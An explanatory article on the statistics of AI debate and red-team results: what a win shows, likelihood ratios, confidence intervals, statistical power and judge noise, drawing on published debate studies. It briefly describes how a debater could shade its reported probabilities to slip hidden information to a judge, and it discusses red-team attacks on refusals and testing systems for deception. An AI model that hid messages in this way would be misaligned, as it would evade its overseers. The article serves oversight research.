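# How many contests are needed before a debate or red-team win counts as evidence

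## What is a win in a debate or a red-team test taken to show?

In AI safety research, a debate is a contest in which two AI systems argue for different answers to a question and a human or AI judge picks the winner. In a red-team test, an attacker tries to make an AI system do something its developer never wants it to do, and a judge decides whether the attacker succeeded. Researchers use these contests when they cannot easily check a system's work themselves, either because the system has more knowledge than they do or because the behaviour they worry about rarely appears unprovoked.

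Each contest ends in a win for one side or, occasionally, a tie, and people treat a win as evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on what they want to conclude from it and on how often the other side would win if the contest were repeated.

### How a debate runs

The method goes back to *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). In that paper's game, two agents see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and then a human judge decides who won. The game is zero-sum (one agent's gain is the other's loss), so each agent tries to maximize its chance of winning.

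Irving and colleagues give the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob, until Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge does not have to think of the passport, because each debater has a reason to bring up whatever damages the other's answer. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, training agents by having them debate copies of themselves should push them towards honesty. Irving and colleagues treat whether it holds in a given setting as an empirical question.

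In the original game, the debaters choose their own answers and may choose the same one. Experimenters usually assign the answers instead, because testing whether debate helps a judge tell right answers from wrong ones requires someone to defend the wrong answer. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about science-fiction stories, each with one correct answer and one tempting wrong one. Two copies of a language model, each assigned one of the answers, could read the story, but the judge could not. In each of three rounds, the copies wrote their arguments simultaneously, seeing only the previous rounds, and they could quote the story through a tool that marked genuine quotations as verified. The judge then read the transcript and chose an answer.

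The experimenters knew the correct answers, so they could measure *judge accuracy*, the share of debates in which the judge picks the side with the correct answer. Human judges were right in 88% of debates and language-model judges in 76%. Among judges who saw only the question and the two answers, accuracy was 60% for humans and 48% for models.

Some formats don't make a debater defend a falsehood. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one model write a solution to a coding or logic problem and let a second model, the critic, decide whether to agree.

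### Consultancy and red-teaming

To find out what the opponent adds, experimenters need a comparison without one. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, introduced *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge asks questions. The adviser has a 50% chance of having to defend the wrong answer, and the judge does not know whether this has happened. They doubled the adviser's length limits so that the judge got as much argument per round as in a debate. With people arguing and judging, judge accuracy was 84% in debate and 74% in consultancy.

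Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people for their opinions before and after a debate or consultancy on scientific and technological topics that few of them knew. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, accuracy changed little, from 51.25% to 48.75%.

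Consultancy resembles much everyday use of AI, in that a person hears one model's case for one answer and decides whether to accept it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) draws this parallel explicitly. But consultancy is harsher than everyday use, because an ordinary assistant may well be right more than half the time. Michael and colleagues meant their set-up as a worst case.

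The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines red-teaming as a systematic search for a system's vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a common kind of test, which starts with a set of requests that the target system ought to refuse. An attack method alters the requests or the system's settings to try to get past the refusals. A judge, which can be a person, another model or a crude rule that looks for certain words, then marks each response as a success or a failure for the attacker. Each attempt is one contest. The share of attempts marked as successes is the *attack success rate*, and a test in which no attack succeeds is a *clean run*.

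An attack success rate depends on more than the target system, though it can look like a property of that system alone. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a different attack procedure or a stricter scoring rule will change the rate even if the model stays the same.

### Three claims that a win may support

People draw at least three conclusions from a win: that the winning answer is true, that the system is honest or safe, and that the winner is stronger than the loser. The same result can be decent evidence for one of these and almost no evidence for the others.

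In debates of the kind Khan and colleagues ran, two copies of the model GPT-4-Turbo argue about a story, and a human judge who has not read it picks the answer one of them defended. Such judges were right 88% of the time, so an onlooker who knows nothing else about the question has fair grounds for believing the answer the judge picked.

The onlooker has learned next to nothing about whether GPT-4-Turbo is honest. Copy B, also GPT-4-Turbo, argued for a probably false answer in that same debate because the experimenters had assigned it that answer. One of the two copies would have won whether the model was a habitual liar in ordinary use or scrupulously truthful, so the win can't help anyone decide which it is (its likelihood ratio is one). The onlooker might learn more from the transcript, for instance if copy B made up quotations.

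The win is no better as evidence that copy A is the stronger debater, because both debaters are the same model. Copy A won either because its answer was easier to defend or by chance.

A debate can reach the correct verdict and still be unsafe. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) observe in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater usually has many ways to win and can pick the one that also serves some other aim. In their mathematical model, a debater reports a series of probabilities, and when the opponent objects to one, the judge checks it but lets small errors pass. The debater can therefore shade each report slightly to slip the judge information about an unrelated matter without hurting its chances of winning. Each round carries only a little information, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

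UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has sketched what a full argument from debate to safety would have to contain. The sketch concerns a system that does AI research inside a company after training by debate. Its developer would have to defend four claims:

- training has brought the debaters close to their best possible play;
- debaters who play that well give wrong answers in no more than a small fraction of cases;
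- the error rate does not climb once the system is in use;
- errors at that rate cannot lead to unacceptable outcomes.

One debate won by the right side does not establish any of these. In the sketch, before anyone uses a research paper that the system has written, the developer runs a debate about it several times, and the paper must be judged true every time.

The idea that a win shows which side is stronger has better support. Irving and colleagues note that an amateur can watch two professionals play one game of Go and conclude that the winner is "likely better", without understanding the moves. But Go gives both players nearly the same task, while a debate with assigned answers can give one side an easier task. Khan and colleagues found that debaters were more persuasive when defending the correct answer, so they had each pair of models swap answers and averaged the results. They counted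 one model as more persuasive only if it won more than half the time overall. Ranking methods then combine many such results into one strength score for each competitor.

Strength in this sense means skill at persuading a judge, and more of it doesn't always lead the judge to the truth. When Khan and colleagues made their models more persuasive, judge accuracy fell in consultancy but rose in debate.

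Red-team results can lead to the same leap from a sample to a general verdict. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a team whose new attack method succeeds in 65% of attempts while an older one succeeds in 40%. The new method did better in those attempts, but calling it the better method is also a claim about attempts nobody has made. That claim can fail even with huge samples if the two rates measure different things. A medical trial would have the same problem if it compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on the old one.

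Kaur sets out three requirements for concluding that a system is safe. The test must be large enough to distinguish a real difference from noise, its inputs must resemble what the system will meet in use, and good behaviour on those inputs must carry over to inputs outside the test. Running more attempts makes a test larger but does not make an unrepresentative set of prompts representative.

### A coin that lands heads 60% of the time

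Contests vary from one run to the next because language models normally choose their words partly at random, judges differ from each other, and the same judge may decide differently on another day. The simplest model of this is a biased coin, with heads standing for a win by the side with the correct answer. Suppose the coin lands heads 60% of the time, which is close to the 57.6% accuracy that Carro and colleagues measured after a debate.

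The 60% is the *win probability*, the long-run chance of a win, which nobody can observe directly. People observe the *win rate*, the share of wins in the contests they held. In ten tosses of this coin, exactly six heads come up only a quarter of the time. Tails outnumber heads in 17% of such series, and another 20% end in a tie. After a single toss, the win rate is either 0% or 100%, and 40% of the time it wrongly suggests that the coin favors tails.

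A *confidence interval* expresses how far the win rate may lie from the win probability. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual recipe for results that are either a win or a loss. With *s* for the observed win rate and *n* for the number of contests, the standard error, which measures the typical size of the chance error, is

√( *s* × (1 − *s*) / *n* ),

and the 95% interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below *s* to 1.96 above it. For 60 heads in 100 tosses the standard error is 4.9 percentage points, and the interval reaches from about 50% to about 70%. Because *n* sits under a square root, halving the width takes four times as many tosses.

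The usual standard-error formula needs a reasonable number of contests. After a single win it gives a standard error of zero, as if the win rate were known exactly. The exact 95% confidence interval after one win in one contest is 2.5% to 100%, which rules out almost no possible win rates.

The 95% means that if people computed such intervals repeatedly, and all their assumptions held, 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that it does not mean this particular interval has a 95% chance of containing that value.

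*Statistical power*, which is considered when planning a test, is the chance that a test of a given size will detect a difference of a given size if that difference exists. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and an investigator who does not know this will call it unfair only if a fair coin would give a result at least that lopsided no more than 5% of the time. In ten tosses, that requires at least nine heads or nine tails, which the biased coin produces about one time in twenty. In 100 tosses, it requires at least 61 heads or 61 tails.

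| Tosses | Interval if 60% land heads | Power to detect the bias |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% to 90% | 5% |
| 100 | 50% to 70% | 46% |
| 1,000 | 57% to 63% | over 99% |

So an investigator with 100 tosses will more often than not fail to detect a real bias, and would then be wrong to report that the coin is fair. A single toss has no power to detect bias, since a fair coin lands heads half the time and neither outcome is unusual.

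Higher statistical power requires more contests. In tests of AI agents, where each run yields a whole score instead of one win or loss, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) estimates that detecting a 2% improvement takes 9 runs per agent for 80% power and 15 for 95%.

All these figures assume *independence*, meaning that the result of one toss has no bearing on the next. Contests often aren't independent, because the same question, judge or attack method is used repeatedly. If a judge misunderstands a question, ten debates on it before that judge may all go wrong, and in the extreme case the ten provide no more information than one. Miller found this problem in a reading test that asks many questions about each passage. Accounting for the shared passages made the standard error about three times as large, the same loss of precision as discarding eight-ninths of an independent sample.

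## How much should one win change a belief?

How far a win should move a belief depends on how much more probable the win is if the belief is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule makes this exact, and it is easiest to use with odds in place of probabilities. Odds of 3 to 1 that an answer is correct mean a probability of 75%, and even odds mean 50%. The rule is

odds after the contest = odds before the contest × likelihood ratio,

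where the *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

Suppose a debate is between answers A and B, one of which is correct, and the judge picks the correct one with probability *a*, whichever it is. If A is correct, A wins with probability *a*. If B is correct, A wins only if the judge errs, with probability 1 − *a*. A win for A therefore has a likelihood ratio of *a* / (1 − *a*). If the judge is 76% accurate, the ratio is 0.76 / 0.24, or about 3.2. Someone who started at even odds now has odds of about 3.2 to 1 that A is correct, or a probability of 76%.

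A loss for A divides the odds by the same ratio that a win multiplies them by, so a win and a loss cancel. After several independent debates on the same question, the combined ratio is *a* / (1 − *a*) raised to the power of A's net wins (wins minus losses). If the judge is right 60% of the time, a record of 54 wins to 46 supports an answer as strongly as 8 to 0.

The table applies this to four accuracies. Carro and colleagues measured the lowest among people judging debates on unfamiliar science, and Khan and colleagues measured the two highest for model and human judges. A probability of 95% means odds of 19 to 1.

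| Judge accuracy | Likelihood ratio of one win | Net wins to go from 50% to 95% | Average debates until one side has that lead | Net wins to go from 1% to 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57.6% | 1.4 | 10 | 60 | 25 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 8 | 37 | 19 |
| 76% | 3.2 | 3 | 5.4 | 7 |
| 88% | 7.3 | 2 | 2.5 | 4 |

Net wins come slowly when the judge is weak. At 60% accuracy, the correct side gains an average of only 0.2 net wins per debate, so a lead of eight takes about 40 debates, or 37 after allowing for the occasional series in which the wrong side reaches that lead first. All of these figures assume independent debates, and mistakes shared across debates raise them.

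### What the starting belief does

The table includes the last column because few interesting hypotheses start at even odds. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1% chance that a system is deceptive, and runs a test that flags 76% of deceptive systems and 24% of honest ones. If the test flags the system, the likelihood ratio is 3.2, so the odds of deception rise from 1 to 99 to 3.2 to 99, which is a probability of about 3%.

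Among 10,000 such systems, 100 are deceptive and 9,900 are honest. The test flags 76 of the deceptive systems and 2,376 of the honest ones, so a flagged system is far more likely to be honest than deceptive.

The same arithmetic can justify overruling a judge. Suppose an assistant is right nine times in ten, and a judge with 60% accuracy rejects one of its answers. The odds that the answer is correct fall from 9:1 to 6:1, still a probability of 86%. Experimenters avoid this complication by starting the judge at even odds. Outside the laboratory, someone has to supply the prior, and people with different priors can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same win.

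The formula *a* / (1 − *a*) also requires the judge to be equally good at accepting correct answers and rejecting wrong ones, and many judges aren't. A judge's *sensitivity* is the share of correct answers it accepts, and its *specificity* is the share of wrong answers it rejects. An acceptance has a likelihood ratio of sensitivity / (1 − specificity). *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the extreme case of a judge that approves every response. Its sensitivity is 1 and its specificity is 0, so its approval has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence that a response is correct.

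The consultancy experiments of Michael and colleagues show a milder version. When the adviser was GPT-4, judges were right 74% of the time if it defended the correct answer and 87% of the time if it defended the wrong one, perhaps because its lies were easy to catch. Judges were therefore 5.7 times as likely to accept GPT-4's answer when it was correct as when it was wrong (0.74 / 0.13). Human advisers were better liars and deceived the judge in 40% of the cases where they defended a wrong answer. Overall accuracy with them was 74%, so judges must have accepted roughly 88% of the correct answers, if the two kinds of case were equally common. That gives a ratio of only 2.2. As evidence that an answer was correct, a judge's acceptance was thus about two and a half times as strong with GPT-4 as with human advisers, although overall accuracy was only six points higher.

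### Evidence about an answer and evidence about a trait

Inferring a lasting trait of a debater, such as honesty, is harder than inferring that an answer is correct. Debates between two copies of one model with assigned answers provide no evidence about such a trait, so suppose that debaters choose their own answers. Suppose also that judges sometimes catch a lie, so honest debaters win 60% of their contests and dishonest ones win 50%.

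A win now multiplies the odds of honesty by 0.60 / 0.50, or 1.2, and a loss multiplies them by 0.40 / 0.50, or 0.8. To add up many such results it helps to take the natural logarithm of each ratio, which gives an amount of evidence in units called *nats*. A win adds 0.182 nats and a loss removes 0.223. If the debater is honest, the average per contest is

0.6 × 0.182 − 0.4 × 0.223 ≈ 0.020 nats.

Going from even odds to 19 to 1 takes ln 19, or 2.94 nats. At 0.020 nats per contest, that is about 146 contests.

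Holding 146 contests does not guarantee the result, because the calculation uses an average. About half of honest debaters will have collected less than 2.94 nats of evidence by then. Roughly one in nine will have won 80 contests or fewer, and a record like that counts slightly in favour of dishonesty. If the debater is in fact dishonest, a developer who started with a 1% suspicion would need about 370 contests on average to reach 95% confidence of dishonesty.

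A judge with 60% accuracy needed only 37 debates to settle which *answer* was correct. Testing for the trait takes more debates because the two hypotheses predict closer win rates. The judge picks answer A 60% of the time if it is right and 40% if it is wrong, a gap of 20 points. For the trait, the predicted win rates are 60% and 50%, a gap of 10 points. Halving the gap cuts the average evidence per contest to about a quarter.

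A high win rate can therefore be worthless as evidence. If honest and dishonest debaters would both win 95% of the time, every win has a likelihood ratio of one, and even a hundred wins in a row don't change the odds that a debater is honest. A low win rate can be more useful. If honest debaters win 30% of their contests and dishonest ones win 10%, a single win triples the odds of honesty. A developer who reports only the win rate leaves out how often a debater without the trait would have won, which is also needed to calculate the likelihood ratio.

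In the essay *The Bottom Line*, two people each own a box, one of which holds a diamond, and they bid for the services of a clever arguer. The arguer writes down the conclusion that favours the higher bidder and then fills in the reasons. The conclusion would have been the same wherever the diamond was, so it is evidence only of who paid more. The arguments may still carry some information. In the sequel, *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, from the website Read the Sequences, the arguer may state only truths but can choose which ones. A buyer who hears that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds, also has to consider what the arguer would have mentioned if the box had been empty.

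How easily a debater can build a good case for a false claim is thus an empirical question. There is some evidence on a related question, whether debaters are more persuasive when they argue for what they believe. A debater can defend a false claim without lying if it believes the claim, so Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, first recorded the opinions of four models on 145 questions with no agreed answer, most of them moral dilemmas. The models then argued both sides of each question against one another, with another model as judge. All four were more persuasive when they argued for what they had said they believed.

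A win in that experiment was weak evidence that the debater had argued sincerely. In the debates where both sides wrote simultaneously, the judge picked the same position in about 85% of its 24 verdicts on a question, whichever models were debating. Most wins therefore reflected the judge's view of the position and would have gone to the debater defending it, sincere or not. When the model GPT-5-chat compared single arguments outside the debates, it rated those that went against the debater's own opinion as clearer and more relevant, so someone who took these qualities as signs of sincerity would have updated in the wrong direction.

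### Judges who may decline to decide

A judge who has to name a winner will sometimes guess, and someone who sees only the verdict cannot tell whether it was a guess. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, AI safety researcher Sam Bowman describes a way around this, in which the judge gives a probability and moves far from 50-50 only on seeing fully satisfactory evidence for one answer. A debater who was clearer and more responsive than its opponent may still get no more than 50-50. Bowman calls this putting precision above recall, meaning that many debates may end without a verdict as long as the verdicts that are reached are right.

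Letting a judge abstain can raise the likelihood ratio, which is then the chance of a confident correct verdict divided by the chance of a confident wrong one. Abstentions count toward neither. When Khan and colleagues discarded human verdicts given with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and accuracy on them was 94%. A confident verdict therefore had a ratio of 15.7, compared with 7.3 for human verdicts in general. Starting from even odds, one confident verdict raises the probability that the chosen answer is correct to just under 95%.

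Abstaining separates strong verdicts from weak ones but doesn't create evidence, since the judge has read the same transcript either way. The discarded third of the verdicts must have been right about 77% of the time, a ratio of 3.3, so discarding them loses some evidence. By these rounded figures, a judge who always decides supplies an average of 1.51 nats per debate. One who abstains below 75% confidence supplies 1.57, so abstaining on a third of the questions doesn't lower the average. A judge who decides every time and also reports whether the confidence was high or low supplies 1.80.

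Weaker judges show the same pattern at lower accuracy. In a 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, some people only read a debate and others went on to discuss it. Across both groups, accuracy after the debate was 61.3%. Keeping only verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 raised accuracy to 75.0% and the likelihood ratio from 1.6 to 3.0, but left just 27.6% of the verdicts.

*The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) reports a similar effect for AI judges predicting the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows users two versions of something to see which does better. Each prediction came from a panel of AI votes, and the paper scores agreement with the real result on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On tests with a statistically clear winner, the panel scored 0.11 when it had to answer every time, which was too low to distinguish from guessing. On the 49% of cases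 where one version led the vote by a wide margin, it scored 0.31, with a confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.56. The researchers tried four thresholds for the margin and this one looked best, so some of the improvement may be luck.

A judge's confidence is useful evidence only if it matches the judge's accuracy. In the human debates run by Michael and colleagues, judges who were at least 95% sure were right 88% of the time. A confidence of 95% implies a ratio of 19, but the measured accuracy implies 7.3. The judges were overconfident even though the scoring rule penalized it. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, minus 0.05 for every extra round requested. Ignoring the deduction for rounds, saying 95% scored −0.07 if right and −4.3 if wrong. A judge who was really only 60% sure but said 95% could therefore expect −1.8, which is worse than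 the −0.97 expected from saying 60% or the −1 from saying 50%.

Bowman reports that in the same project, after months of practice, judges still confidently chose the wrong answer on 6% or 7% of the questions. Even if all the correct verdicts, 84% of the total, had been confident, the ratio of confident correct verdicts to confident wrong ones could not have been much above 13.

### Rules for choosing a winner

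A judge can change when a verdict is given, by abstaining, and can also change what counts as winning. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) gives the example of a politician who wants to know whether past rises in the minimum wage went with higher or lower productivity. The politician asks two economists, one on each side, for four historical examples each, and can check that the examples are genuine. But both economists can find four examples whatever the overall record looks like, so their success has a likelihood ratio of one.

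The politician would learn more by making the task harder in a way that favours the economist with more examples. For instance, the politician could give extra credit for countries with seven letters in their names. The number of letters has nothing to do with wages, but an economist with 32 supporting cases is more likely to have one that fits than an economist with 8.

Heckett and Conitzer turn this into a general method. Before the debate, the judge announces a random ranking of all the arguments either side might make. Each side then presents one argument, and the higher-ranked one wins. Suppose the right side has 10,000 arguments available and the wrong side has 100. Each of these 10,100 arguments is equally likely to rank highest, so the wrong side has the top one with probability 1 in 101. A win has a likelihood ratio of 100 because the right side has 100 times as many arguments.

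For the politician, ranking single examples would give a ratio of only 4 (32 to 8). Ranking sets of four examples raises the ratio to about 514, because 32 examples make 35,960 sets and 8 examples make 70. If each economist also knows what the other could say, a different rule brings the error below 1 in 10,000. Under this rule, the judge randomly marks a few possible arguments on each side and decides in advance, by coin toss, which marked argument beats which. A marked argument beats any unmarked one. The side with many options will probably find an argument that beats everything its opponent could use.

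They show that such a rule can err less often if it decides certain pairings at random. In one constructed example, a rule that does this errs 5% of the time, while every rule that always names a definite winner errs at least 5.6% of the time. They also show that finding out whether an error-free rule exists for a given debate is NP-complete, which means it belongs to a class of problems widely believed to have no method that stays fast as the problems grow.

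These rules are hard to use mainly because they assume that the judge can verify each argument, commits to the rule beforehand, and has reason to think that the right side has more arguments. If a true answer rests on one decisive argument and a false one has a hundred superficially acceptable arguments, the ranking rule picks the false answer 100 times out of 101. The size of the list is also a problem, since with 200 historical periods to draw on, the politician would have to rank about 65 million sets of four for each economist.

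### Where the likelihoods come from

An obvious objection is that all of these calculations take the judge's accuracy as given, even though debate is meant for questions where nobody can check whether the judge was right. A conclusion calculated from an invented likelihood ratio is unsupported, even if the arithmetic is correct.

The usual approach is to measure the judge on questions with known answers and apply the result to other questions. Lee and colleagues do this for AI judges that mark responses as correct or incorrect. They compare the judge's marks with human labels on a sample of responses to estimate its sensitivity (the share of correct responses it approves) and specificity (the share of incorrect responses it rejects). If a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, for example, its approval multiplies the odds that a response is correct by 3, and its rejection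 divides them by 7.

Such measurements are also uncertain. If a judge is right on 76 of 100 test questions, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 68% to 84%, so the likelihood ratio of a win could be anywhere from 2.1 to 5.4. Going from even odds to a 95% probability might then take two net wins, or it might take four. Lee and colleagues find that, in one typical case, estimating a model's true accuracy with an interval ten percentage points wide takes about 200 labelled examples, even with unlimited verdicts from the AI judge.

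A larger problem is that the measured accuracy may not hold for new questions. Human judges were right 88% of the time about science-fiction stories, but *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports that they were right 70.1% of the time after debates on COVID-19 claims, which cuts the ratio from 7.3 to 2.3. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) estimates AI judges' error rates from a labelled tenth of the data and finds that these rates also vary substantially with the judge and the models it is judging.

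*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that a judge's error rates can differ between the models it marks, and that ignoring the difference can reverse a comparison. It scores judges by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 0 for a useless judge and 1 for a perfect one. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 when marking one model's answers and 0.09 when marking another's. If its sensitivity and specificity were equal in each case, those scores would mean likelihood ratios of about 2.2 and 1.2. In one comparison, applying the error rates measured on one model to both models led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. Fiedler recommends measuring the judge separately on each model before assuming that its error rates carry over.

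For debate, Bowman describes training judges extensively on questions whose answers can be checked, then having them judge harder and stranger ones. Bowman calls it a big open question whether the judges would remain accurate on those. Judging how much a win reveals about a trait such as honesty is harder still, because it requires measuring how often honest and dishonest debaters win. That measurement needs debaters whose honesty is already known, and the dishonest ones must be as skilled as the system under suspicion.

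## How noisy are the outcomes of judged debates?

At least five things can change the verdict in a debate: the question, which debater must defend the correct answer, the order in which the judge sees the arguments, who the judge is, and what the debaters happen to write. Experiments have measured the effect of each. Many of these measurements come from the 2024 study by Khan and colleagues, which included a tournament of more than 23,000 debates.

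### A tournament between 20 debaters

The science-fiction stories used in these debates had a median length of about 7,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Khan and colleagues took the questions from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test. They kept only questions that every reader answered correctly with unlimited time and that fewer than half answered correctly after 45 seconds with the story. They also capped each argument at 150 words because model judges tended to prefer longer arguments, even worse ones.

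The experiment used 20 debaters built from four 2023 language models: GPT-4-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and Claude 1.3. Some debaters wrote a single draft of each argument. Others used *best-of-N*, in which they wrote several drafts and a second model picked the one most likely to persuade the judge. Others revised their draft after reading a critic's comments, and some combined the two methods.

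Khan and colleagues ran a Swiss-style tournament, in which debaters with similar records meet and no pair meets twice. They stopped after four rounds of ten matches, whereas matching every pair would have taken 190 matches. In each match, the two debaters argued 291 questions, then swapped answers and argued them again. The 40 matches produced 80 win rates from 23,280 debates. GPT-4-Turbo judged every debate twice, with the order of the two answers swapped the second time.

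They used the win rates to calculate each debater's strength on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. A 400-point gap on this scale means the higher-rated debater has ten-to-one odds of winning. Each debater had an overall rating and separate ratings for arguing the correct side and the incorrect side.

### How precise are 76% and 88%?

The tournament measured persuasiveness. To measure judge accuracy, Khan and colleagues had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 other questions, with GPT-4-Turbo as judge. They found that more persuasive debaters lead to more accurate verdicts.

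The best-known results, 76% accuracy for model judges and 88% for human judges, come from a smaller set of 47 questions. The 21 human judges were selected from 30 people for agreeing with one another and explaining their verdicts well. They judged both debate and consultancy, with and without being able to question the debaters or the consultant, and gave 953 verdicts, or roughly 240 for each of the four conditions. If the verdicts were independent, the 95% interval around 88% would run from 84% to 92%.

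The judgments weren't fully independent, because about five people judged each question in each condition. The most cautious approach is to count only the 47 questions, which widens the interval to between 79% and 97%. On the same count, the interval around the model judges' 76% is 64% to 88%.

Later work narrowed the conditions under which debate helps. Khan and colleagues had already found that it did not help when the judge had the same information as the debaters. GPT-4 judging its own debates did worse than GPT-4 using simpler methods on nine of ten public benchmarks. Michael (2024), in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, pointed out that Khan's model judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time, which made consultancy an easy baseline to beat. Michael's group trained a better-calibrated judge and again found that judge accuracy in debates rose with the debaters' skill. A Google DeepMind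 team found no benefit on science and general-knowledge tests with no text hidden from the judge.

Carro and colleagues survey the field in their 2026 study and call the results mixed. They cite Elasky and colleagues, who found that debate helps only when the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The 76% and 88% figures are therefore best read as results for 2023 models arguing about a text the judge could not see.

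### Which answer a debater has to defend

Having the correct answer helped stronger debaters more than weaker ones. When two copies of one model debate and the judge is right 76% of the time, the copy with the correct answer has odds of winning of about 3.2 to 1, which is equivalent to an Elo advantage of 200 points. That is about the same as the 201-point gap between the overall ratings of GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo when each chose the best of 16 drafts.

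Having the correct answer helped a debater about as much as being the far better model, so swapping answers is worthwhile even though it doubles the number of debates.

### The question itself

Swapping answers matters even when neither answer is known to be correct, as in the 2025 study by Carro and colleagues. They began with 300 questions of opinion and kept the 145 on which all four debating models (o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) gave consistent views when asked repeatedly and in different wordings. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the judge. When both sides wrote simultaneously, each pair of models debated every question twice, swapping sides, and the judge read each debate in two orders, for a total of 1,740 debates and 3,480 verdicts.

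The 85% agreement mentioned earlier among the judge's 24 verdicts on a question is far more than luck would produce. A judge who tossed a coin would average 58%, which is above 50% because 24 tosses rarely split exactly evenly.

This strong effect of position also casts doubt on the finding that sincere debaters were more persuasive. When two debaters hold different opinions, either both are sincere or neither is, so a sincere debater faces an insincere one only when they share an opinion. The sincere debater then argues for the position they both prefer, and the insincere one argues for the position they both reject. If the judge, which is also a language model, tends to share the debaters' opinions, sincere debaters will win more often even if sincerity adds nothing to their arguments. Carro and colleagues propose measuring the judge's opinions too, which would help separate the two explanations.

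The ranking of the models is more reliable. In simultaneous debates, o3 won about 70% of the time, averaged over its three opponents. Counting each of the 145 questions only once gives an interval of 63% to 77%. The other models were closer together, and their order depended on the format. GPT-4o was 53 Elo points ahead of Gemini 2.0 Flash when both sides wrote simultaneously, and 6 points behind it when they took turns.

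### Speaking order and position on the page

When debaters take turns, the second speaker can answer everything the first has said and has the last word. Carro and colleagues measured how much this helps in 290 debates for each pair of models. If order made no difference, the second speaker would win about 145 of them, and would win between 128 and 162 in roughly 95% of such series. In five of the six pairs, the second speaker won more than 162 debates, or at least 56%. With 290 debates, each pair's win rate has a margin of about six percentage points either way.

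Such large counts are unlikely to be luck, but speaking order may not fully explain them. The first speaker chose its position after reading a description of the judge, which the researchers had written to conflict with the model's own opinion. Models often switched sides to suit the judge described, but the real judge had instructions to be objective.

Carro and colleagues had each model speak first in one of the two debates on every question. They argue that this rules out any effect of the assigned positions, but it does so only when the two models choose opposite positions. When both choose the same one, the first speaker defends it in both debates and the second speaker defends the other. The models often believed that other position, and the judge may have found it more convincing regardless of who spoke last. A repeat of the study would probably show the second speaker ahead again,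 but it would need fixed positions to show how much of the lead comes from speaking second.

To compare the models, they used an *exact binomial test*, which calculates how often a fair coin would produce a result at least as lopsided as the one observed. They left out ties, such as when the same position wins whichever model defends it. They also had to allow for false alarms because they tested six pairs of models. If the models did not differ and the tests were independent, six tests at the 5% level would produce at least one "significant" result 26% of the time.

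Their remedy was the *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure*. It sorts the six p-values (the probabilities the tests calculate) from smallest to largest and compares them with limits that rise in equal steps from 0.83% for the first to 5% for the sixth. It then accepts every result up to the last one that meets its limit. This keeps the expected share of false alarms among the accepted results, called the *false discovery rate*, to at most 5%. Five of the six pairs passed when the models took turns, and all six when they wrote simultaneously.

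In a simultaneous debate neither side speaks last, but one answer still has to come first on the page. Khan and colleagues found that model judges favoured answers in certain positions. Of their three model judges, GPT-3.5-Turbo had the strongest bias, while the human judges had little. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its verdict when the answers were swapped, and in a quarter of those cases it remained more than 98% confident.

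Judging each debate in both orders cancels order bias on average. It also shows which verdicts change with the order, and those verdicts are not evidence of which side argued better. An experimenter who has each debate judged in only one order, even one chosen at random, cannot tell these verdicts from sound ones.

### The judge

Khan and colleagues also gave the transcripts of all 40 tournament matches to two other judges, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo. The three judges disagreed on the overall winner in seven matches.

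Those disagreements are less serious than they sound, because no two judges found clear but opposite winners in any of the seven matches. Each match consisted of 582 debates, so a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about four percentage points. In all seven matches, at least one judge's result was within that margin of a tie. With GPT-4-Turbo as the only judge, nine of the 40 matches were too close to call, and a new set of questions could easily reverse their results.

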